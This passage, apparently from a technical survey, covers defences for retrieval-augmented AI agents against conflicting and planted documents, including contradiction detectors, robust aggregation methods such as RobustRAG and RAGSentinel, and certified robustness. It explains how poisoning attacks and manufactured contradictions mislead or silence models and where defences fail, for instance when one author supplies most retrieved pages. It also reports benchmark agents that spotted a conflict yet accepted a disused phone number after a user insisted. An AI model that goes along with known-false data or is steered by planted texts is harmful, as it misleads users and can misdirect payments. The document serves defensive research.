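$$a_i \neq a_j \quad \text{for some } i, j$$

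The researchers note that this condition is looser than contradiction. Two results can suggest different answers without either ruling the other out, so the 25 per cent is better read as the share of questions with differing answers. The share with strict contradictions is probably lower. Only one annotator labelled each question. When a researcher rechecked 50 of the questions, agreement on whether there was a conflict was 0.615, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

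Few contradictions among retrieved documents are likely to be deliberate. Among the 458 queries that Cattan and colleagues examined, experts attributed 115 conflicts to differing opinions or research findings, 62 to outdated information and only five to misinformation. The researchers had chosen queries likely to produce conflicts, so these numbers don't measure how common each cause is in ordinary searches. They still suggest that a contradiction on the open web is weak evidence of an attack. A contradiction may be stronger evidence in a company's supplier records, where two account numbers for one supplier should be rare.

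### Comparing claims in pairs

A contradiction detector usually works in three steps. It first extracts short claims from each document, such as "the museum opens at ten on Sunday". It then pairs claims about the same entity, attribute and period. Finally, it labels each pair as entailing (if one claim is true, the other must be too), contradicting, or neutral (neither claim determines whether the other is true). The labels come from either a natural language inference (NLI) model, which is a classifier trained on labelled sentence pairs, or a general language model instructed to do the same task.

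With *k* documents, each can be paired with *k* − 1 others. This counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

Suppose the agent retrieves four documents about the museum: its current web page, the forum post, a newspaper listing and a leaflet from 2023. They form 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs.

| Pair | Sunday opening times | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Web page and forum post | Ten; noon | Contradicting |
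| Web page and newspaper | Ten; ten | Entailing |
| Web page and leaflet | Ten now; eleven in 2023 | Neutral |
| Forum post and newspaper | Noon; ten | Contradicting |
| Forum post and leaflet | Noon now; eleven in 2023 | Neutral |
| Newspaper and leaflet | Ten now; eleven in 2023 | Neutral |

Both contradictions involve the forum post. If the chunker had separated the leaflet's date from its timetable, the leaflet would also seem to contradict the other three documents, and the detector would flag five of the six pairs.

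Twenty documents form 190 pairs. If each of the four museum documents contained five claims, comparing every claim with every claim in the other documents would take 150 comparisons, so discarding unrelated claims early saves computation. Comparing pairs also misses contradictions that appear only when three documents are considered together. If one says the museum opens at ten, another says its shop opens an hour later, and a third says the shop opens at noon, any two can be true together, but not all three.

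*Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a system that compares documents when they enter the store. It searches for similar chunks from other files, and GPT-4o mini judges whether each pair conflicts. In one test with 860 chunks, the search selected 617 of the 369,370 possible pairs. GPT-4o mini found 78.7 per cent of the conflicts among those 617 pairs, and 95.1 per cent of the pairs it flagged were real conflicts.

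The conflicts the model missed were typically between chunks that were identical except for one name or number. The model detected the difference but treated it as immaterial. This is a serious weakness for an agent that handles opening hours or bank accounts. A simple program that compares the numbers in matching fields would catch many such cases.

Contradictions between independently written texts were harder to find. The model detected 67.4 per cent of 190 real contradictions between Wikipedia passages. It found 75.2 per cent of the explicit ones and 53.6 per cent of those that required reasoning. Some of these passages were worded too differently for the similarity search to pair them, so the system would have caught 59.5 per cent with that step included.

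Zahweh and colleagues built a second check for the five chunks retrieved for a question. Its prompt asked the model to identify one pair of claims about the same entity, period and attribute that gave incompatible values. As the number of claims in a passage rose from one to six, the share of conflicts the check found fell from 86.3 to 52.0 per cent, because the format limited the model to a single pair. Extracting the claims first and checking each one would avoid this problem but require more model calls.

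### ConflictRAG

To save on those calls, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictRAG*, put a small classifier in front of the language model. It turns each document, together with the question, into a vector *e* and combines the two vectors of a pair:

$$f_{ij} = [\,e_i;\; e_j;\; |e_i - e_j|;\; e_i \odot e_j\,]$$

The semicolons indicate that the parts are joined end to end. The third part is the absolute difference between the vectors in each entry, and the fourth is their entry-by-entry product. The classifier uses the joined list to label the documents as conflicting or not. If its confidence is below 0.7, GPT-4o mini labels them instead.

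Five documents form ten pairs, and the small classifier settled 73 per cent of pairs alone. The classifier and GPT-4o mini together judged 90.8 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 95.1 per cent when GPT-4o mini judged them all, and reduced the cost per question from 6.8 to 2.6 cents. For an agent that pays invoices, the greater accuracy of using GPT-4o mini for every pair would easily be worth the extra 4.2 cents per question.

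The system then responds according to the type of conflict. For a factual conflict, it prefers the source that scores best on qualities such as authority and recency. For a change over time, it prefers the latest source, and for a difference of opinion, it presents all the views. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three question sets. The inference filter finds contradictions with an NLI model, then answers from a consistent subset of the documents. The prompting baseline has GPT-4o mini find, classify and resolve conflicts in one call.

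| Method | ConflictQA | NQ-Conflict | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 49.2 | 53.4 | 46.8 |
| Inference filter | 57.8 | 61.5 | 55.1 |
| Prompting baseline | 63.1 | 65.3 | 60.5 |
| ConflictRAG | 68.9 | 71.4 | 65.8 |

A single well-designed prompt achieved most of the gain over ordinary RAG. ConflictRAG's lead of five to six points is also slightly overstated, because GPT-4o graded the answers and seems to have scored them higher for their format. When the researchers removed the notes about conflicts and graded the answers again, correctness fell by 2.2 to 2.5 points. They estimate the remaining lead at 3.1 to 3.7 points.

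Sorting conflicts by type helped: when the system treated every conflict as factual, its correctness on NQ-Conflict fell from 71.4 to 63.5 per cent. However, GPT-4o wrote the conflicts in that set, and a language model estimated the sources' authority from their text. An attacker could probably raise that estimate by writing in an official style, and a provenance record would help prevent this.

### Measuring whether an answer admits the conflict

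An answer can be correct and still hide from the user that the sources disagree. ConflictScore measures this. A language model splits the answer into claims and labels every retrieved document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. Let *D*⁺ be the documents that support a claim and *D*⁻ those that contradict it. The claim is contested if neither group is empty. One score is the share of the answer's claims that are contested, and the other is the average over its claims of

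$$\frac{|D^-|}{|D^+| + |D^-|}$$

Lower scores are better. Of the four museum documents, two support the answer "The museum opens at ten on Sunday", one contradicts it and one is irrelevant. The answer's only claim is contested, so the first score is 1 and the second is 1/3. The answer "The museum and a newspaper give ten, but a forum post gives noon" can score 0 on both, because a document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of the claim.

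In tests on 2,293 cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash identified 90.1 per cent of the contested claims, and 98.0 per cent of the claims it labelled as contested were contested.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues then asked three models to write reports from documents known to conflict. About half of the claims were contested, and telling the models to acknowledge disagreement hardly changed that proportion. With the most detailed instructions, GPT-5.4 Mini's share fell from 51.3 to 50.2 per cent, while Qwen3 32B's rose from 53.9 to 55.8 per cent. This may be partly due to how contested claims are counted. If the program splits "the museum gives ten, but a forum post gives noon" into two claims, it may count each as contested even though the full sentence states the conflict.

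The scores can also help a model correct its answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the researchers told models which of their claims were contested and asked them to answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 89.0 per cent, although more careful instructions alone had raised it to 86.8 per cent. Among the questions with detected conflicts, the model corrected 74 per cent of its 50 wrong answers and changed 2.9 per cent of its 171 right answers to wrong ones.

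In one example, a model had correctly said that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. Several retrieved documents said that chewing was illegal too, and the model changed its answer. ConflictScore gives every document equal weight, so a claim that many poor sources repeat can look better supported than the truth.

### How well models resolve conflicts

In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 5,781 sets of conflicting evidence. For three types of conflict, the model had to find the correct answer. GPT-5 was the most accurate on two of them, scoring 68.0 per cent on changes over time and 61.5 per cent on misinformation, though it had also helped to write some of the conflicting evidence. On the third type, flawed chains of reasoning, no model exceeded 44.3 per cent. The models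 date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

For the other three types, there was no single correct answer, and the model had to summarise all the evidence fairly. Yang and colleagues measured how much each piece contributed with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. They imagine adding the *n* pieces of evidence one at a time, in every possible order, and give piece *i* the credit

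$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[\,v(B_\pi \text{ with } i) - v(B_\pi)\,\big]$$

Here *π* is one of the *n*! orders, *B* is the evidence added before piece *i* in that order, and *v* measures how probable the summary is given the evidence added so far. The formula averages how much adding piece *i* raises the summary's probability.

All seven models favoured the first piece of evidence. In Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of ambiguous cases, it received 69.0 per cent of the credit, compared with about 34 per cent if credit had been split evenly among the average of 2.9 pieces. When the evidence was shuffled, whichever piece came first still dominated.

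This bias matters for retrieval because systems often place the highest-ranked document first. A false document written to closely match the expected question can therefore rank higher and then have more influence on the summary. Shuffling the documents would at least stop it from always coming first.

The models' internal activity suggests that they detect conflicts they fail to resolve. Using Llama 3.1 8B's internal values, a simple classifier could distinguish conflicting from consistent evidence well for most types of conflict. Yang and colleagues also adjusted those values to counteract the model's preference for early evidence, which raised its accuracy on changes over time from 19.5 to 38.7 per cent. The adjustment requires access to the model's internals, so it doesn't work with models available only through a company's interface.

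The form of the evidence also matters. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with both written passages and entries from a knowledge graph, a database of short facts such as "Roma, filmed in, Mexico City". On questions that either source could answer alone, GPT-5.1 gave exactly the right answers 87.3 per cent of the time when the two agreed, 51.9 per cent when the passages were false and 32.1 per cent when the database entries were false. Models asked to answer directly tended to favour the database entries, so a false row in a supplier database may be more likely to mislead a model than a false paragraph. Most models did better when they had to list every candidate answer and explain the case for each before choosing.

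An agent also has to notice a conflict before it acts. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 238 simulated tasks in three settings. In the first, the user makes a request based on a false claim, such as asking for an import tariff on the assumption that sushi comes from Korea. In the retail setting, a customer's email address matches a record but the name does not. In the personal assistant setting, the agent finds both a current and an outdated contact record. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of six models handled correctly, as checked by people.

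| Model | False fact | Customer identity | Outdated record |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 67.6 | 38.0 | 67.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.1 | 73.1 | 56.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.0 | 50.5 | 79.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 53.5 | 62.0 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.9 | 50.5 | 62.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.5 | 11.8 | 23.0 |

No model was reliable in all three settings, and success in one was a poor predictor of success in the others. Some models also noticed a conflict but went along with it anyway. In one task, models including GPT-5.1 accepted a phone number marked "Not in Use" after the simulated user insisted on it.

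In most of these tasks, the user's claim conflicts with a record or a known fact, so they are only indirect evidence of how agents handle documents that conflict with each other. The personal assistant tasks come closest to testing this. Each model tried each task once, and several of the models are small, inexpensive versions. Lyu and colleagues recommend that real systems check customers' identities in ordinary software, in which case the model's performance on the retail tasks would matter much less.

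### What to do about a conflict

An agent that finds a conflict can report it, search for more evidence, prefer one of the claims, or decline to answer.

Reporting a contradiction works well when the user only wants information. The travel assistant can say that the museum's website gives ten and a forum post gives noon. Models do this better when they are given the type of conflict or identify it first. In tests by Cattan and colleagues, telling a model the correct type raised the share of suitable responses by 24 percentage points on average, and asking it to identify the type first raised it by nine. The improvement was largest for differences of opinion, where Gemini 2.5 Flash's share rose from 36.2 to 73.3 per cent when it classified the conflict first.

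A user can also resolve conflicts before anyone queries the system. Zahweh and colleagues built a system that keeps a conflicting chunk out of the store until a user chooses the old version, the new one, both, or a replacement. In their test, 860 chunks produced 173 cases to review, of which only seven were false alarms. However, the simulated reviewer always knew which version was true, and a real employee might not.

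A calendar entry needs a single time, so an agent creating one can't just report both conflicting times. Searching further helps if the new evidence is independent of the old. Fetching the museum's own page again, or calling the supplier on a number already on file, can resolve the contradiction, but another web search may only find copies of the same mistake.

If the agent prefers the newer or better-sourced claim, it should take the date and source from the provenance record, since anyone can write a recent date into a document. When it has no good reason to prefer either claim and a payment depends on the answer, it is often best to decline to pay. If the documents disagree about opening hours, the user would probably rather have both times and a warning.

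### Passing trust from one document to another

A comparison between two documents can also help to judge a third. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, link documents that agree, contradict each other or share a source. Users rate some of the documents as reliable or unreliable, and the system gives every document *i* a trust score *τ*ᵢ between 0 and 1 by minimising

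$$\sum_{\text{agree}} w_{ij}(\tau_i - \tau_j)^2 + \sum_{\text{contradict}} w_{ij}(\tau_i + \tau_j - 1)^2 + \lambda \sum_{\text{rated}} (\tau_i - y_i)^2$$

The first sum is small when linked documents that agree, or share a source, have similar scores. The second is small when the scores of contradicting documents add up to 1, so they can't both be highly trusted. The third keeps the scores of rated documents close to their ratings *y*ᵢ, which are near 1 for reliable documents and near 0 for unreliable ones. The weight *w* reflects confidence in the link, and *λ* sets the importance of the ratings.

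Suppose the museum's page contradicts the forum post, and a blog agrees with the post. Without ratings, the total is zero if the museum's page scores 1 and the other two score 0, but also if those scores are reversed or all three are 0.5. The links show which documents are on the same side, but not which side is right. If a user rates the museum's page as reliable, with *y* = 1, only the first solution still gives zero, so the blog scores 0 even though nobody rated it or compared it with the museum's page.

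Li and Chen planted false documents for half of their test questions and simulated ratings for 30 per cent of all documents. The table shows results with GPT-4o mini on two question sets.

| Method | Correct answers | True documents among the five retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 31% | 51% |
| Ratings, without passing on trust | 36% | 62% |
| Trust passed along agreement and contradiction links | 44% | 79% |
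| Shared-source links added | 49% | 92% |

The third row best shows what comparing documents can add. The experiment in the last row simulated its sources by putting true and false documents in separate groups, so the source links revealed much of what the system was supposed to discover.

The method still improved answers when 40 per cent of the ratings were wrong, but those errors were random. An attacker who repeatedly rated their own documents as reliable would create errors that all favour those documents, and Li and Chen did not test this. The formula also treats every contradiction as a sign that at least one document is unreliable. If the detector mistakes a change over time for a contradiction, two accurate documents from different years will lower each other's scores.

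### Undisputed falsehoods and manufactured disputes

All of these methods need something to compare. If the forum post is the only document retrieved, there are no pairs to check, and the false opening time goes undetected. If the agent also retrieves a copy of the post, an NLI model will label the pair as entailing, which looks like confirmation. ConflictScore gives an answer based on these documents its best score, 0, because none of them contradicts the answer.

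This is most likely with recent events, private facts and obscure subjects, which few documents cover. A model's trained knowledge is also least likely to help with the first two. A lack of contradiction is therefore useful evidence only if the agent has retrieved independent sources that would probably have mentioned the correct answer.

Attackers can also plant contradictions to stop a system from answering. When Zahweh and colleagues added altered versions of documents to a store, the system seldom repeated the false details, but with one ranking method, the share of affected questions it declined to answer rose from 32.0 to 42.5 per cent. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that planted contradictions made search agents refuse to answer between 12 and 82 per cent of questions, depending on the model and the test.

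If an agent declines to answer whenever its documents disagree, anyone who can add a document can block an answer. Ignoring every doubtful source would prevent this, but the agent would then miss a visitor's honest report that the museum had closed early for repairs. A builder can instead let a doubtful source trigger a further check without letting it decide the outcome. After reading the forum post, the assistant would fetch the museum's page again and, if the page still listed ten, put the visit in the calendar for ten.

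## Limiting how far a few false documents can sway the answer

Comparing documents can show that two opening times conflict, but the agent may have to answer before anyone finds out which is right. Another group of defences limits how much a few documents can change the answer, whatever they contain, without trying to identify which are false.

### What a few planted texts can do

In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues planted five false texts per question in a store of millions, and the systems they tested gave the wrong answer the researchers had chosen about 90 per cent of the time. The size of the store offered little protection because the model receives only the few highest-ranked passages. If a system retrieves five passages, five false texts that closely match the question can fill all five places.

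Later tests used fewer planted texts, and the attacks still often succeeded. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) put one false text among the ten passages retrieved for each question. Three small open models with no defence gave the attacker's answer 32 to 61 per cent of the time, depending on the model and question set. Larger models may do better when the other nine passages are accurate. In Lai and Huang's tests, however, GPT-5.1 was given only the false passage and adopted most of the false answers about recent events.

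### Answering from each passage alone

In ordinary RAG, the model reads all the passages together, so one passage can change how the model uses the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed RobustRAG, which prevents this with an isolate-then-aggregate strategy. The model answers the question from each passage separately, and a program combines the answers. A false statement or an injected instruction can then corrupt only the answer from its own passage.

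RobustRAG's main method counts keywords rather than identical answers, because differently worded replies can mean the same thing, such as "Ten o'clock" and "The museum opens at ten o'clock". The program discards every reply of "I don't know", extracts the keywords and short phrases from the remaining replies, and counts how many replies contain each one, so repetition within a passage can't raise a count. It drops the keywords whose counts fall below a threshold, sorts the rest alphabetically, and gives them to the model with the original question. The model writes its final answer from these keywords, without the passages.

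Suppose the travel assistant retrieves ten passages about the museum's Sunday hours, and a keyword needs three supporting replies to survive.

| | Two false passages | Four false passages |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with "ten o'clock" | 8 | 6 |
| Replies with "noon" | 2 | 4 |
| Keywords that survive | ten o'clock | noon, ten o'clock |

With two false passages, "noon" falls short of the threshold, and the model receives only the correct time. With four, the model receives both times, as it would with three. The correct time still has more support, but the final prompt lists the keywords without their counts, so the model can't tell which time more passages support.

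RobustRAG's actual threshold depends on *n*, the number of passages that produced an answer:

$$\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta)$$

For short answers, the default settings are *α* = 0.2 and *β* = 3. With ten answers, the threshold is then two, lower than in the example, so a false keyword can pass if two passages support it. A higher threshold stops more false keywords but also removes correct ones that only a few passages support.

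Keywords lose much of the content of a long answer, so Xiang and colleagues built a version that combines the answers as the model writes them. At each step, the model calculates the probability of every possible next token separately for each passage, and the program adds up each token's probabilities. One passage can contribute at most 1 to any token's total. If the top token leads by more than a set margin, the program uses it. Otherwise, it uses the token the model would choose without any retrieved text.

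### What a certificate guarantees

A test with particular attacks shows only how well a defence handles those attacks. Certified robustness is a proven minimum for the quality of an answer under every possible attack of a given size. Let *k′* be the number of passages an attacker can add, and let $\mathcal{R}$ contain every answer the system could give, whatever those passages say. If *M* scores an answer *r* against the correct answer *a*, the certified score is

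$$\tau = \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} M(r, a)$$

For a short question, *M* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A certified score of 1 means no attack of that size can make the system answer incorrectly. Certified accuracy is the share of test questions with a certified score of 1.

An attacker can write any text, but the keyword threshold leaves a limited number of cases to check. In the museum example with two false passages, "ten o'clock" appears in eight genuine replies, so it always survives. A word that appears in no genuine reply can reach a count of only two, so it never survives. The attacker can affect only words found in one or two genuine replies, such as "café", by raising their counts enough to pass the threshold. The certification program tries every combination of these borderline words, runs the model on each, and records the worst answer.

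Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions about recent news from RealtimeQA. With Mistral 7B, the keyword method answered 71 per cent correctly without an attack, compared with 69 per cent for ordinary RAG. Assuming one malicious passage among ten, the keyword method's certified accuracy was 38 per cent, which means that for 38 of the questions the answer stays correct whatever the malicious passage contains, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence.

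The remaining questions have no guarantee, but the system often answered them correctly anyway. Its accuracy on the same questions was 72 per cent under the two attacks that Xiang and colleagues tried. Across their tests, RobustRAG cut attack success rates from highs of 90 per cent or more to about 10 per cent. Without a defence, prompt injection had the highest success rates, while false content succeeded 37 to 86 per cent of the time.

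A certificate is stronger evidence than most filters have. Nasr and colleagues defeated defences that had looked nearly perfect in static tests, but a better attack can't invalidate a certificate as long as the attacker stays within the assumed number of passages. However, calculating the certified score requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be genuine, so builders can use it to compare systems on a benchmark, but users can't use it to check whether the answer to a new question is safe.

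### Using rank to choose between documents

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also begins with one answer per document, but uses the answers to select documents rather than keywords. It compares the answers in pairs for contradictions, then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents. The model then receives the full text of the selected documents.

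Keeping the full text helps with longer answers. In a test of writing short biographies, with no attack, GPT-4o mini scored 80.1 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG, 81.0 with ordinary RAG and 61.2 with RobustRAG's keyword method. On RealtimeQA, a false document in first place reduced accuracy from 77 to 45 per cent with ordinary RAG and from 76 to 70 per cent with ReliabilityRAG. When the false document was in tenth place, ReliabilityRAG's accuracy stayed at 76 per cent.

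Shen and colleagues prove that the selected set is very likely to contain no malicious document if there are many documents, at most a fifth of them are malicious, and the contradiction detector makes few enough mistakes. With a perfect detector, the method works whenever fewer than half are malicious.

For larger searches, a second version draws small samples from 50 documents, favouring those near the top of the ranking. The first document has about 175 times the weight of the last. An injected instruction reached the final selection for 61.4 per cent of questions when it was in first place and 0.8 per cent when it was in last place.

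Rank therefore helps only if false documents have trouble reaching the top. Shen and colleagues argue that this is difficult in web search, where operators have fought ranking manipulation for more than two decades. A company's document store may rank by similarity alone, which put the false forum post above the museum's own page in the earlier example. If only those two documents answer the question, each forms a consistent set of one, and the tie-break selects the forum post. The experiments don't show how often an attacker would reach the top, because the researchers placed the malicious document at a chosen rank. A builder with provenance records could weight documents by source instead of search rank.

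### Finding the majority with embeddings

Two systems from 2026 represent the passages as vectors and look for the majority group, instead of generating a separate answer from every passage.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) forms every possible subset of a fixed size from the retrieved texts and joins the embeddings in each subset into one long vector. It then looks for the subset whose vector lies closest to more than half of the others, and gives the model a weighted average of that subset's embeddings.

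The guarantee requires most subsets to contain no false text, which is stricter than requiring most texts to be true. If *K* is the number of retrieved texts, *ε* the number of false ones and *n* the size of each subset, the condition is

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

Tan and colleagues mainly took subsets of three from eight texts, which gives 56 subsets. One false text leaves 35 clean subsets, more than half, but two leave only 20. In their main tests, they poisoned 20 per cent of the texts, or 1.6 out of eight. If they rounded this up to two, those tests fell outside the guarantee.

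PRA-RAG still performed well in these tests. On questions from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches, it cut attack success against Vicuna 7B from 33 to 1 per cent and raised accuracy under attack from 35 to 68 per cent. When there was no attack, it lowered accuracy from 73 to 63 per cent. Its certificate is weaker than RobustRAG's because it limits how far the combined vector can move but doesn't guarantee a correct answer. For Mistral 7B on one question set, the limit was about 70 degrees (1.23 radians), which allows a large change in meaning.

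RAGSentinel, from August 2026, measures how each document changes an encoder's internal representation of the question. The encoder is a separate language model that the defender chooses. If *h*₀ represents the question alone and *h*ᵢ represents the question with document *i*, the change is

$$\delta_i = h_i - h_0$$

After limiting unusually large changes, the program subtracts the average change to remove what the documents share, mainly their common topic. It then finds the geometric median of the results *z*ᵢ, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

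$$c = \arg\min_x \sum_i \lVert x - z_i \rVert$$

A median resists outliers better than an average does. If eight passages give an opening time of ten o'clock and two give noon, the average is 10:24, but the median is still ten. RAGSentinel scores each document by its distance from the geometric median and from its nearest neighbours, and keeps only the lowest-scoring documents, up to half of the total.

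With one false document among ten, RAGSentinel cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG attacks to between 3 and 11 per cent on the three small models. Attackers who knew the method but couldn't query the encoder did only slightly better. With two false documents, the success rate stayed below 14 per cent.

The guarantee assumes that fewer than half of the documents are false and that the encoder's representation clearly separates false documents from true ones. A builder can't check the separation for a live question without already knowing which documents are false. Quan and colleagues argue that a false claim leaves a geometric trace that attackers can't easily erase, but the program measures each document's distance from the others. It therefore detects disagreement rather than falsehood, and a true document among nine false ones would be the outlier.

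### Stopping planted texts during retrieval

A system can also try to keep planted texts out of the top results. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, December 2025) describes two ways to do this. Both target attacks that add a little text to an irrelevant document so that the document ranks highly for a particular question.

RAGPart splits each document into fragments, for example five, and computes an embedding for each. It averages the embeddings of every combination of three fragments, which gives ten versions of the document. It then runs the search with each version and keeps the documents that appear most often. If the text an attacker added is in one fragment, averaging weakens its effect. RAGMask instead starts with a longer list of results and hides short stretches of each document in turn. If hiding a stretch sharply lowers the document's similarity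 to the question, RAGMask deletes that stretch and ranks the documents again.

The researchers tested four retrievers and four kinds of attack on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Without a defence, the retrievers returned at least one planted document for 10 to 91 per cent of questions. RAGPart reduced this to at most 8 per cent and RAGMask to at most 9.

RAGPart and RAGMask appear to reduce ordinary performance by more than the small loss Pathmanathan and colleagues describe. Averaged over the four retrievers, the share of questions for which the system found at least one correct document fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with RAGPart and 61 per cent with RAGMask. The RAGMask figure also comes from a different configuration than its attack results.

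The researchers acknowledge that neither method can stop a false statement that plainly answers the question. They give the example of a document that names Berlin as the capital of France. The forum post about the museum would also get through.

### The cost of separate answers

With ten passages, RobustRAG's keyword method makes ten short calls to the model and then one more for the final answer. The first ten calls can run at the same time, and each contains only one passage, so the method takes less than eleven times as long as ordinary RAG. Xiang and colleagues found that their two methods took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. Quan and colleagues measured an average of 3.15 seconds per question for RobustRAG on Natural Questions, compared with 0.49 seconds for ordinary RAG and 0.99 for RAGSentinel. In tests by Tan and colleagues, RobustRAG took about 26 seconds and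 PRA-RAG about six. The wide range suggests that the delay depends heavily on how a builder runs the calls.

Isolation also makes it harder to combine evidence. Suppose a user asks when the museum that owns a particular painting opens on Sunday. One passage names the museum and another gives its hours, but neither answers the question alone. The model may respond "I don't know" for each passage, and RobustRAG then discards the evidence needed to answer.

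HotpotQA tests this kind of question. The table shows results from Quan and colleagues with Mistral 7B. In the attack tests, one of the ten passages was a PoisonedRAG text.

| Method | Natural Questions: correct, no attack | Natural Questions: attack success | HotpotQA: correct, no attack | HotpotQA: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 71% | 40% | 73% | 60% |
| RobustRAG | 64% | 11% | 57% | 30% |
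| RAGSentinel | 69% | 4% | 68% | 9% |

RobustRAG lost 16 points of accuracy on HotpotQA and seven on Natural Questions, and it stopped fewer attacks on HotpotQA. When Tan and colleagues tested it without an attack, RobustRAG lowered Vicuna 7B's HotpotQA accuracy from 55 to 44 per cent but slightly raised Mistral 7B's.

ReliabilityRAG gives the model several full documents for its final answer, but it may have the same difficulty. In the experiments, it first removed any document that wasn't enough by itself for the model to answer the question. Xiang and colleagues suggest dividing a complex question into simple ones and running the defence on each. For the painting, the assistant would first ask which museum owns it, then ask about that museum's hours. This requires more calls, and if the first answer were false, the assistant would look up the wrong museum's hours.

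Lower attack success also doesn't always mean more correct answers. On Natural Questions with the planted text present, RAGSentinel let through fewer attacks than RobustRAG but answered fewer questions correctly (63 per cent versus 69 per cent).

### When false passages are no longer a small minority

The systems that combine or select retrieved passages all rely on false passages being a minority, but they differ in how small that minority must be. The table applies their conditions to ten retrieved passages.

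| System | Condition | Most false passages allowed |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG, default keyword settings | False answers stay below the threshold | One, if at least six passages produce answers |
| ReliabilityRAG | At most a fifth are false | Two |
| PRA-RAG, subsets of three | More than half of the subsets are clean | One |
| RAGSentinel | Fewer than half are false | Four |

These are upper limits, since ReliabilityRAG and RAGSentinel have the further conditions described above. In practice, RAGSentinel failed at about the limit in the table. With four or more PoisonedRAG texts among ten, the attacker's answer became more common than the correct one.

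The number of genuine passages that answer the question matters more than the total number retrieved. Shen and colleagues found that, on average, only 19 to 31 per cent of the Google results in their question sets contained the correct answer word for word. Some others may have worded it differently, but ten results often contain only two or three clear statements of the answer, so two false passages could match or outnumber them.

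RobustRAG's threshold is especially weak when five or fewer passages produce an answer. The default formula then gives a threshold of one or less, so a keyword from a single false passage survives. Xiang and colleagues lowered the threshold for such cases so that the program wouldn't discard every keyword.

To test several malicious documents at once without running short of results that contained the answer, Shen and colleagues replaced results that lacked it with reworded copies of results that had it. On this set, with four malicious documents out of ten, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52 per cent of RealtimeQA questions correctly, compared with about 26 per cent for RobustRAG. The comparison is fair, but a real search would seldom return so many documents containing the answer.

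### Many pages from one author

One person who adds a few documents to the store can supply most of the passages retrieved for a question. The Natural Questions collection contains about 2.7 million documents. Ten new pages would make up about four millionths of it, but they could fill all ten places in the results if they matched a question better than any other document.

Suppose nine of those pages falsely give noon as the museum's opening time, and the tenth, the museum's own page, correctly gives ten o'clock. Because these methods favor the majority, RobustRAG would keep "noon" and drop "ten o'clock". ReliabilityRAG would select the nine pages that agree, and RAGSentinel would probably remove the museum's page as an outlier.

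Xiang and colleagues expect a trusted search engine to keep an attacker from controlling most of the top results, and Tan and colleagues argue that planting so many texts would cost too much. Both arguments are plausible for popular questions on the web, but weaker for an obscure question with few genuine pages or for a database of support tickets that anyone can submit. Language models have also lowered the cost of writing many versions of the same claim. None of these studies measured how often attackers get a majority of the results for a real question.

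Additional passages are useful evidence only to the extent that their errors are independent. If five sources are each right 80 per cent of the time and make mistakes independently, the chance that most of them are right is

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i}\, 0.8^{i}\, 0.2^{5-i} \approx 0.94$$

If four of the five sources copied the fifth, the chance is still 80 per cent. An attacker can also produce copies more easily than five sources under separate control.

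A system could therefore count sources instead of passages. RobustRAG can already generate a single answer from a group of passages, but it groups them by rank. A builder could use provenance records to group them by author or website instead. If all four false passages in the example came from the same forum account, "noon" would have only one supporting answer, which is below the threshold of three.

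Grouping depends on accurate information about who controls each source. Someone with four accounts or four websites would still get four votes, and rewording each page would hide the copying from a program that compares text. Honest sources also copy each other. Of the six passages that correctly give ten o'clock, three might come from the museum's own website and three from newspapers that reprinted its press release. All six would depend on the museum, and counting them as one source would remove the correct time as well.

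For some facts, such as a museum's hours or a supplier's bank account, only one source has direct knowledge, so counting how many others agree adds little. Ten invoices with the same new account number could all come from one fraudster.

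## Keeping a memory to check new input against

An agent's memory, the records it saves in one session and reads back in later ones, can supply evidence from before suspicious documents arrived. For example, a fraudster's ten invoices can outweigh one genuine document, but they can't change an account number that the company confirmed and saved last year. This works only if the records are up to date and did not come from untrusted documents, and current memory systems have trouble with both conditions.

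### What a record needs

A bare note that the museum opens at ten on Sunday lets an agent notice that a new page gives eleven, but doesn't help it decide which to use. A more useful record would look like this:

| Field | Entry | Use when a new document disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Museum, Sunday opening time: ten | Finding the record and comparing the value |
| Source | The museum's timetable page, with a saved copy | Comparing the two sources |
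| Dates | Saved on 3 March, valid until the summer timetable | Telling a change from a contradiction |
| Confirmed by | The user, who phoned the museum | Deciding whether the new document may replace the record |
| Replaced | Eleven, from the 2023 leaflet | Restoring the old value if the change was false |
| Used in | Sunday's calendar entry | Finding what else to correct |

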